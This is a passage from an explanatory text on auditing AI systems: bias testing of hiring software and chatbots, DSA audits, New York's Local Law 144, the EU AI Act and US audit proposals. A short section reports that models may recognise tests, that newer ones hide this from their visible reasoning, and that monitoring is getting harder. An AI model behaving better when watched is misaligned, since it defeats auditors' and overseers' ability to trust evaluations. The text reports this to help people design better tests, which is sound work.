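The audit had some sensible protections. Wilson and colleagues kept their test methods secret from pymetrics and had the final say over what they published. The company paid their university before seeing the findings, and had 30 days to fix any problem before the researchers could discuss it publicly. However, they worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics supplied and assumed that the code and data were genuine, partly because they had watched an employee build and release a model in the same way. The audit is good evidence that the standard product kept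 the company's promise in 2020, but much weaker evidence that the product was fair more broadly.

### Testing chatbots

A chatbot usually produces text rather than decisions to accept or reject people, and its answers to the same question may vary. The auditor therefore has to turn those answers into something that can be counted.

In a *paired-prompt test*, the auditor sends two prompts that differ only in a name. One might ask what salary Daniel should request as a warehouse supervisor, and the other what Danielle should request. Suppose the auditor sends 500 such pairs, and the chatbot recommends the same salary in 440 of them, a lower one for the woman in 40 and a lower one for the man in 20. If the name made no difference, the 60 unequal pairs should divide about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time.

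The auditor should also send some requests twice with the same name. If Daniel's recommended salary often differs from one attempt to the next, a difference between one Daniel and one Danielle is weak evidence of bias. Using several names for each group helps too, because a name can also suggest age, class or religion. If the answers are long advice, the people who rate them should not know which name the auditor used.

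*Simulated accounts* show how a product treats different kinds of user over time. To test a companion chatbot, an auditor might register accounts with stated ages of 13, 16 and 30 and follow the same script with each. The script could begin with loneliness, move on to dieting and eventually mention self-harm. The auditor would count how often the chatbot suggested getting help, encouraged the behaviour or began a romantic role-play. The auditor could also register an account as an adult but mention homework and a thirteenth birthday, to see whether the product responded to signs that the user was a child.

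Adults can operate all these accounts, so no child has to see the results. But adults may misjudge how a 13-year-old writes, so teenagers could help make the scripts more realistic. If the product stores information about its users between sessions, the conversations should also last for days or weeks, since a single exchange may not show how it responds to someone who depends on it.

Models can answer the same request differently depending on who the user appears to be. In the Transluce tests mentioned earlier, the differences were small on average, but the models reasoned longer and more critically when the user appeared to work at an AI company, according to Krywko. An auditor who tests only from an account that looks like a researcher's may therefore get unrepresentative results.

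Auditors can also check whether a chatbot is honest about itself. In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute released RealityTest, which examines whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It covers text and speech in five languages and draws on how real users ask the question.

To test privacy, an auditor can give a chatbot an invented phone number from one account and try to extract it from another. The auditor can also ask the company to delete a conversation and later check whether the chatbot still uses information from it. Failing to recover the number suggests that the chatbot resists the methods the auditor tried, but only an inspection of the company's records could show whether the company had deleted the data.

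The auditor should also test the system's explanations, because a plausible reason may have nothing to do with the decision. If the hiring software lists the lack of a forklift licence as the reason for a rejection, the auditor can add a licence and resubmit the application. If the result stays the same, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The auditor should repeat this with many applications, since they may have missed the cut-off by different amounts.

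### How tests can mislead

The same ratio is weaker evidence when the sample is small. If the software advanced 20 of 50 men and 8 of 25 women, the ratio would again be 0.80, but the *z* would be only about 0.7. A gap at least that wide would occur by chance about half the time. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.70. With so few applications, the auditor can't rule out serious bias or confirm that there is any. To get a clearer result, the auditor can collect more applications or combine several periods, provided that the software did not change between them.

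In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 men and 100,000 women, rates of 40% and 39.5% would give a *z* of about 2.3, although the ratio is 0.99. An auditor should report the size of a gap as well as whether chance could explain it.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. At the usual threshold, about one comparison in 20 will look significant even if the software treats everyone alike. To reduce false alarms, auditors can choose the main comparisons in advance and require stronger evidence when they make many comparisons. The pymetrics auditors adjusted their results this way.

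Unrealistic inputs are harder to correct with statistics. Invented applications are often tidier than real ones, and software that handles them fairly may do worse with spelling mistakes or foreign qualifications. Real data can be unrepresentative too. For its bias test, pymetrics used a group of earlier applicants for other jobs, all of whom had answered an optional survey. By the company's count, more than 75% of players answered it. The company compared its records with those of four clients and found no sign that particular groups were refusing to answer. It also said that it retested its models on the people who actually applied. This is a good safeguard, but the auditors did not check it.

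A product may change after the test, so the auditor should record the version, settings and date, and keep a fixed set of inputs to run again after each update. If the answers change noticeably, the company should repeat the full test. The auditor also needs some new inputs each time, or the company could tune the product to the old ones.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Auditors can respond by making their tests resemble ordinary use, with unfinished conversations, typing errors and no obvious question about ethics. They can also vary the account and the apparent user, as Transluce did. Checking a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is less reliable than it was. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but that newer ones no longer visibly do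 so. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when nothing indicates that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use do not let auditors anticipate new problems. An auditor could combine the two methods by using staged tests to look for rare or dangerous behaviour, then comparing the model's answers to routine test requests with a sample of real conversations, with personal details removed by the company. If the model was noticeably more careful in the tests, the auditor would have reason to distrust favourable test results.

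## Reporting the findings and getting faults corrected

The auditor has to write up the test results so that somebody can act on them. The retrained hiring software, for example, met the four-fifths rule for sex and for race but had a ratio of only 0.68 for Black women compared with white men. A report that mentioned only the two passes would be accurate but would leave out the main problem.

### What a usable report contains

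| Part of the report | What it might contain for the hiring software | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Warehouse jobs; sex, race and the two combined; not age or disability | To see what nobody tested |
| Version | The retrained model, its settings and the test dates | A later update may behave differently |
| Criteria | A minimum ratio of 0.80, fixed before the test | To know that nobody moved the threshold afterwards |
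| Method | Selection rates in 1,800 real applications | To repeat the work or find a mistake in it |
| Access refused | The company withheld its training data | To know what the auditor could not rule out |
| Findings by severity | Serious: 0.68 for Black women | To decide what to fix first |
| Confidence | The underlying ratio is probably between 0.56 and 0.84 | To know how far to trust each finding |
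| Payment | The company chose and paid the auditor | To judge the auditor's independence |
| Company's response | It accepts the finding and will retrain the model by March | To hold the company to a date |
| Re-examination | In six months, or after the next major update | To know when the result expires |

An audit report should record severity and confidence separately because a serious fault can be hard to confirm. Suppose a companion chatbot encourages self-harm in one of 2,000 test conversations and the auditor can't reproduce it. The fault still belongs at the top of the list, with a note that it happened once. A broken link in the privacy notice is easy to confirm but trivial. To grade severity, the auditor can ask how many people the fault affects, how badly it hurts them and whether anyone can undo the harm.

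The company should accept or dispute each finding separately. For each one it accepts, it should give a fix, a deadline and the name of the manager responsible, because the auditor cannot later check a general promise to keep improving fairness.

The auditor also needs to check carefully whether the fix worked. Suppose the company retrains the model, and among 1,800 new applicants it advances 98 of 300 Black women instead of 86, while white men do as well as before. The ratio of Black women's rate of advancement to white men's then rises from 0.68 to 0.78. But a rise at least this large would occur by chance roughly one time in six even if the software had not changed. The auditor can get a clearer answer by running the old and new versions on the same applications, which removes the differences between the two groups of applicants. As with any repeated test, the auditor should also add some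 new applications.

### Who should see it

A hired auditor normally delivers the report to the company, and most such reports stay there. The employers who buy the software, the regulator and the applicants it ranks could also use the report, but each needs different information from it. The company's engineers need every failed test case, while an applicant mainly needs to know whether the software treats people like them worse and how to challenge a decision.

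The best argument for full publication is that it lets outsiders check the work. They can recalculate a ratio, notice a missing group or compare this year's promises with last year's. Publication also makes it harder for the company to mislead people by quoting one favourable sentence from a critical report. Some reports on commercial AI are already public, including those of the monitors who examined the online lender Upstart.

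Companies have reasonable objections to publishing audit reports. A detailed account of how to make a chatbot produce dangerous instructions would help people who want those instructions. Reports can also contain personal data and trade secrets. Rejected applicants could use a published ratio of 0.68 in a lawsuit. That may be good for the applicants, but it gives other companies a reason to commission a narrower audit, or none. Managers may also be less frank with an auditor if they expect their words to be published.

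Auditors can meet most of these objections by redacting the public report instead of withholding it. The report should still include the scope, criteria, results and any access the company refused, and the auditor can add the details of a security fault once the company has fixed it. The fear of lawsuits is harder to address through redaction, because the results themselves are the damaging part. A legal duty to publish would at least stop companies from avoiding that risk by withholding the results.

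### The Digital Services Act audits

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced a large body of published audits. The Act covers subjects such as how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to children. Many of the systems involved use AI, including *recommender systems*, which choose the posts and videos each user sees.

Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. In its published response to one of these audits, Google (2025) explains that the company pays for the audit and that the auditor grades compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Holznagel (2025) writes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the auditor must recommend specific measures if the opinion is not positive. The public version of the audit report may leave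 out sensitive information.

Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The results below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

| | Reports of late 2024 | Reports of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | 19 | 23 |
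| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Obligations graded positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations graded positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations graded negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors graded few individual obligations negative, but most services failed overall because a handful of failures can be enough for a negative overall opinion. In 2025 only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive overall opinion. Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives a different count, with 18 of 19 reports in the first round adverse or qualified.

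The fall from 11% to 6% may overstate progress, because the three grades add up to 100% in both years and so leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. Facebook and Instagram had so many of these in 2025 that they received no overall opinion. KPMG also sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Temu and XNXX, which should have been in the second round, had published no report by December 2025.

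In 2025, the obligation that services most often failed to meet was telling people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative grade for this, up from 15%. They gave no negative grades for recommender systems, although they had given some before. A platform could still recommend harmful videos to teenagers and meet the obligations audited there, which are to explain how the system chooses content, let users change its settings and offer a version that does not use profiling.

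### What the auditors left out

Holznagel, who read most of the first reports, found that EY's audit of Facebook reached no conclusion on 14 provisions. The European Commission was investigating the company on these points, and EY reasoned that the Commission might have evidence EY had not seen. An industry group that includes the large firms had recommended this approach in many such cases. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if their opinion later conflicts with the Commission's. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that explicitly allows auditors to skip these subjects.

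EY also avoided interpreting the law. For Facebook, it used the legal text as the audit criterion, sometimes adding Meta's definition of a vague term. Its contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. This approach again raises the problem of judging a company by its own principles. For example, the law requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after a user chose it. Holznagel notes that EY did not raise the issue.

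Auditors often described their tests too vaguely for readers to judge them. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule they studied bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. Meta had stopped showing any advertisements to users it identified as minors, but its auditor, EY, accepted the ages users had stated, so a 12-year-old who entered a false birth year would count as an adult. For YouTube, EY reported that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how the platform separates minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate.

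TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was more open about its limits, acknowledging that it could not get enough evidence to assess every change to the recommender systems during the audit period. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms passed based on claims with little published support. If this pattern continues, auditors will have a reason to hide their doubts. However, the comparison covers only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

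A wider study, *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), examined all 19 reports from the first round and found similar, significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency data.

Some auditors avoided the algorithms almost entirely. In its report on YouTube, EY stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. This is a serious omission, because these are the systems outside researchers have the most trouble examining, and the law gives auditors access to the relevant data.

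### A critical auditor loses its client

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting for its first audit. FTI gave opinions even on subjects under investigation, and it was the only auditor in the first round to give a platform's handling of risk a negative grade. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems affected the risks the law covers. X also told FTI that it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce the assessment.

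X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, arguing that the Commission might reach a different view. X hired another firm, BDO, for the second round, and BDO withheld its conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, X received no negative grades on individual obligations in that round, but the overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations.

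Albert notes that changing auditors is legal and that some European rules on other audits require it. X may also have improved in some areas. But X could replace an auditor that criticised its risk assessments with one that gave no opinion on them, without any other body's approval. Random assignment of auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment, would have prevented this.

### The latest reports, and who gets faults fixed

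Companies began publishing the third round of Digital Services Act risk reports in late 2026. Some were still missing on 1 December, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. These guidelines give auditors a more definite criterion than the law's general wording.

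Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and drive users to less safe sites. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI's independence is encouraging, but Pornhub has not changed the product after two negative findings.

Companies' own risk assessments now give more space to generative AI. Scott and Jahangir report that Google added the risks of people using AI to think about suicide and of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Peers (2026) records in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission also put ChatGPT on its list of very large search engines in August 2026. The audit duty therefore now extends to one of the most widely used chatbots.

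Platforms that have agreed to fix serious faults have usually done so under pressure from the European Commission. On 30 November 2026, it made binding Meta's promises to simplify how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content and challenge decisions, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to comply. EY had reached no conclusion on several of these obligations in its first audit of Facebook.

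AliExpress, the Chinese marketplace, is a similar case. In the first round, its auditor gave no opinion on how the company assessed and reduced risks. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal and unsafe goods and found, among other faults, that sellers could easily get round product checks by listing goods in the wrong category. The company had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan for fixing its handling of risk, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*.

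On 3 December 2026 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk reports. Meta can still contest the finding.

If auditors skip whatever the Commission is investigating, they might avoid wasting money on repeated work, but companies get no independent recommendations on the faults that worry regulators most while the investigation runs. Investigations can take years, whereas the auditor is there every year with access to the company's data.

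### Do audits change products?

The classic evidence that audits can get faults corrected comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified faces by sex, and compared its errors across sex and skin tone. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, examined what happened after the first audit publicly named the companies. It retested their products and also tested products from companies the first audit had not covered. Birhane and colleagues credit *Gender Shades* with meaningful improvements to products in use.

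The follow-up suggests that publicly naming companies helps get faults corrected, since the named companies had a clear fault to fix and a reason to fix it quickly. It can't prove this, because it covered only a few companies and the named ones weren't chosen at random. Face analysis was also improving quickly at the time, so the named companies might have reduced their errors anyway. The other companies are an imperfect comparison because they had no earlier result to show how much they had improved over the same period. A company that knows how it will be tested can also improve its score on that test without improving as much elsewhere.

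Birhane and colleagues reviewed many more audits. They sorted 341 academic studies into audits of products or models, audits of datasets, audits of the wider setting in which people use a system, and writing about auditing itself. They also examined selected audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and governments. They described the consequences of these audits without counting them, and concluded that concrete changes by companies or governments are "fairly uncommon".

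Birhane and colleagues found that academic auditors rarely accompanied their results with demands for concrete change. Of the abstracts on products and models, 32.5% mentioned some form of the word "bias", but only 14% mentioned "accountability". This is a crude measure, since an author can demand a change without using the word "accountability".

Journalists' audits had the clearest results. Their work contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. A liver transplant allocation algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients was discontinued after another investigation. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear, partly because the firms publish so little.

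HireVue, the hiring vendor that ORCAA audited, stopped using facial analysis. But it announced changes only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, so it is hard to credit the audit alone.

In the audits that led to change, the auditors named a particular company or product, made a specific demand and publicised the results. They often worked with the people affected, or with lawyers and officials who could put pressure on the company. Birhane and colleagues found that these choices mattered more than whether the company had hired the auditor or whether the audit took place before or after release.

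This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. Outside universities, Birhane and colleagues looked mainly at prominent organisations, whose best-known audits are famous partly because action followed. Journalists may have published many other specific, well-publicised audits that companies ignored. The review also counted media coverage as a form of impact, but coverage does not show that a company corrected its product.

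### Audit-washing

A weak audit can do more harm than no audit if people trust it. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, observe that governments are adopting audits to make companies answer for the harm their systems cause. They argue that audits will fail to do this while people use the word "audit" for very different kinds of examination and adequate standards are missing. Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices* reports their warning that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst can distract people from a harm or even excuse it.

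They still think audits could hold companies to account under better rules. Manheim and colleagues likewise call auditing promising but warn that current approaches can be harmful.

A reader can often detect audit-washing by comparing the company's claim with the auditor's report. Suppose the hiring company announces that "an independent audit confirms our software is fair". If the company will not release the report, the claim deserves little weight. If the report is available, the reader can check whether the auditor called the software "fair" or only found that one ratio reached 0.80. The version and date in the report may show that the company has since replaced the audited model. A missing result for Black women would matter more than several good results for other groups.

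Subjects on which the auditor reached no conclusion are also worth looking for, because a company can easily present them as a clean record. After changing its auditor, X could truthfully have said that it had no negative grade on any individual obligation, but a reader who checked the previous year's report would have found criticisms missing from the new one. A narrow scope isn't audit-washing in itself if the report lists what it left out, as the pymetrics audit did.

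Defenders of early audits can reply that nobody starts with good ones, because companies have to learn to keep records, auditors have to learn to test algorithms, and critics need published reports to criticise. Audits under the Digital Services Act offer some support for this. Albert, one of their sharpest critics, accepts that they give some basic view of how platforms comply. Holznagel learned from EY's report that Facebook starts to treat a user as a frequent offender after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the user's access for only 24 hours. Outsiders can now argue about whether that is strict enough.

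But practice does not always lead to improvement. The campaign group Liberties compared what platforms wrote about risks to elections in the first two rounds and found no meaningful progress, even though it had recommended changes in between. Early habits can also become the accepted standard, so Holznagel objects to treating the first reports as a model for later ones. The case for tolerating imperfect audits is strongest where the reports are public and someone with authority responds to their gaps. Outsiders learn very little from a private audit with a flattering press release, and the company may learn mainly that a weak audit was enough.

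## Where law and government agreements require audits

A company that expects a bad result from a private audit can choose not to commission one. A legal duty removes that choice only if the law clearly covers the company and somebody checks that it complies. New York City's law on hiring software was an early attempt to make bias audits compulsory, and it has had problems with both coverage and enforcement.

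### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. The software company in the earlier examples would have no duty under the law, but it could still commission one audit and pass it to its customers. The city's rules let an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' data if that employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The pooled ratio may look better than that employer's own.

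An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use it. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or the software company, or hold a financial interest in either. The audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest, so this is usually a second-party audit in the sense used here. The auditor needs no licence or accreditation.

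The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The ratios do not cover age or disability. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may omit its impact ratio but must still report its size and selection rate.

The auditor compares groups' selection rates if the tool selects applicants, or the share of each group scoring above the overall median if it scores them. The median comparison can miss bias at the top of the ranking. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 14 men and six women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

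The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to ask for another selection process, though it doesn't have to offer one.

A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of violations could cost a company several hundred thousand dollars, but only if the city noticed and pursued them.

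### Few audits in public

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job applicant might. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every 20 employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used any hiring software, or may have used it only for jobs elsewhere. Others may have believed the law didn't cover their tool. The students may also have missed some documents, although a notice they couldn't find after a determined search is of little use to an applicant. From outside, all these employers look the same as one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

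Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.80. This may be because most hiring tools meet that threshold, or because employers with lower ratios don't publish them. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 has a strong reason not to, since a discrimination claim could cost far more than the fine. It could stop using the tool, decide that the law doesn't apply or just not publish the audit. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to how hiring software performs in general.

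### How an employer can decide that it is exempt

Much depends on how the employer uses the software. The law covers a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" a person's judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. The employer must do one of three things:

- rely on the tool's output alone;
- give the output more weight than any other single factor;
- use the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

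Suppose a warehouse operator weights the ranking at 30% in its hiring decision, a recruiter's reading of the application at 35% and a phone interview at 35%. The ranking carries less weight than either other factor, so the operator could conclude that it needs no audit. But the ranking could still decide every close case between applicants, and Black women could do worse because of it.

Few employers assign such exact weights. An employer may say that its recruiters look at the ranking and then make up their own minds. Checking this claim of human oversight would require records of how often recruiters depart from the ranking. The employer itself judges whether its recruiters decide independently and doesn't have to report that judgement to the city, so an outsider can't easily find employers that judged wrongly.

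A better rule would cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer gives it. It could also require employers to declare which tools they use and why they consider any of them exempt. This would mean more paperwork for small businesses, but it would give the city a list to check.

### The State Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a critical review of its enforcement. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

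They also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, and about three quarters of the calls didn't reach the department. Some applicants who did notice a problem may therefore have struggled to report it.

The 17 cases are only possible violations because the Comptroller's staff, like the students, had difficulty telling offenders from exempt employers. Still, the department found only one, which suggests that it wasn't looking very hard. Relying on complaints is also a particularly weak way to enforce this law, because rejected applicants who never received a notice may not know that software ranked them. The employers that ignore the law most completely are therefore the least likely to attract a complaint.

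### Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. For almost all of them, the provider does the assessment itself. A company that sells hiring software would check its own quality management system, compare its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it designed and monitors the product as those documents describe. It would then sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product. A customer could easily mistake the mark for outside approval,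 although the Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine the software.

Two kinds of system may need assessment by an outside examiner, called a *notified body*. The first is biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces. The provider may assess such a system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that the EU has approved. Otherwise it needs a notified body, so the slow progress on European standards could lead to more outside assessments. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

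The second kind is AI built into products already covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The AI check becomes part of the product's existing assessment. If a notified body must already assess a medical scanner, it also examines the scanner's AI.

National authorities approve notified bodies, which must be competent and independent of the provider. But the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, and so still has an incentive to look for a lenient one.

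The EU's lawmakers explained in the Act that professional certifiers had experience with product safety but that other high-risk uses involved different kinds of risk. They therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", though the European Commission can later extend it to hiring and the other listed uses. The argument is reasonable, since requiring thousands of audits before enough auditors exist could lead to many bad audits. But the limit leaves discrimination in hiring, one of the best-documented harms of AI, to the seller's own judgement.

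Self-assessment is still stronger than a voluntary promise, because authorities can demand the provider's documents, order it to correct or withdraw the product, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also gives providers less room to exempt themselves than New York gives employers. A provider can argue that a system on the list performs only a narrow task, such as converting applications into a common format, and poses no significant risk. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as ranking software does.

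The rules for hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on sale by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. So the AI Act doesn't yet require even a self-assessment from most sellers of hiring software in Europe. The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms and search engines to have yearly outside audits.

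### Three American states

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing calls from American policymakers, companies and advocates for independent assessment. Most of the new measures concern frontier developers. Of the three states usually named together in accounts of these measures, only Illinois has ordered companies to undergo audits.

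| Measure | Status and timing | What it does | Who may audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026; audits every year | Orders frontier developers to undergo audits | An independent third party |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in 2026; working groups come first | Has a state agency convene groups to write standards and procedures for verifiers | To be settled through those standards |
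| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026; registration from January 2029 | Creates a public register of AI auditors | Anyone on the register, for the audits it covers |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 | Orders a study of how to license auditors | To be recommended by the study |
| Federal discussion draft | Dated June 2026; not law | Would license auditors of frontier developers | A licensed organisation independent of the AI industry |

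The Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also requires developers to publish and annually update a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to issue a report before releasing a new or modified frontier model. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. These rules matter because the public can still learn very little from a compulsory audit, as the Digital Services Act audits showed.

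The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on the Illinois and California measures, so it has reason to present them favourably. It compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, whose reputations depend on the accounts they approve, and cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

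A more basic objection is that Illinois has ordered audits that nobody is formally qualified to do. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column republished by CPA Practice Advisor, slightly overstates the problem when it argues that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist, since non-profits such as METR and government institutes already test frontier models. But none holds a recognised qualification for auditing a frontier developer, and few have had the access that a thorough audit needs.

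California and Virginia have started by working out who should be allowed to audit. This might prevent a rush of poor audits, but neither state's measures in the table oblige a developer to hire an auditor. Illinois, by contrast, will create demand for audits immediately, and people writing standards in the other states could learn from the first ones. But weak early audits could become the model for later ones, a danger the first Digital Services Act reports also posed.

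### The federal draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a non-binding discussion draft by two members of Congress (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), gives the most detailed definition of an auditor. It would put the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, in charge of licensing *independent verification organisations*.

An applicant for a licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would report its sources of funding and revenue and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. A consultancy that earned most of its income by advising AI developers might not qualify, though it could meet New York's definition if it had no involvement with the tool it was auditing.

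The applicant would also submit a plan covering:

- the tests and measures it would use to judge a developer's controls;
- how it would check that the developer had followed the law;
- how it would prescribe corrections and verify that the developer had made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models changed.

The third item addresses auditors' common complaint that companies ignore their recommendations. The director would have to revoke an organisation's licence if it lost its independence, if it departed seriously from its plan, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. An auditor would therefore have its own reason to be strict, much as an insurer of AI agents does.

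The difficulty lies in the word "acceptable". The draft treats risk reduction as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model helping to make certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

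Two competent auditors could disagree widely about this, with one putting the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 and the other at one in 100,000. No tests could quickly settle which was right, and the auditors would also have to weigh that chance against benefits such as faster medical research. An impact ratio is far easier to check. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends, and that experts don't agree on the main risks. The draft also asks the auditor to judge whether the developer has followed its own published safety plan, which an auditor could do more reliably.

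The draft covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year. Only those with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a safety plan. A computing threshold is easy to verify, but it could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

Breaking the draft's transparency rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. Those rules would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Large developers would have up to a year to publish their first plans, so the duty to have a published plan might last only about two years. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws that regulate AI model development, which could displace Illinois's audit duty, depending on the section's final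 wording.

Some other federal proposals would make participation voluntary, including the clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Later White House statements name Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

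The accord calls on companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
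3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer gives the external auditor someone to report to besides the managers whose work it has examined. This is better than having those same managers hire the auditor, receive the report and decide what to do about it. But none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings, so outsiders may never learn that an auditor found a serious fault.

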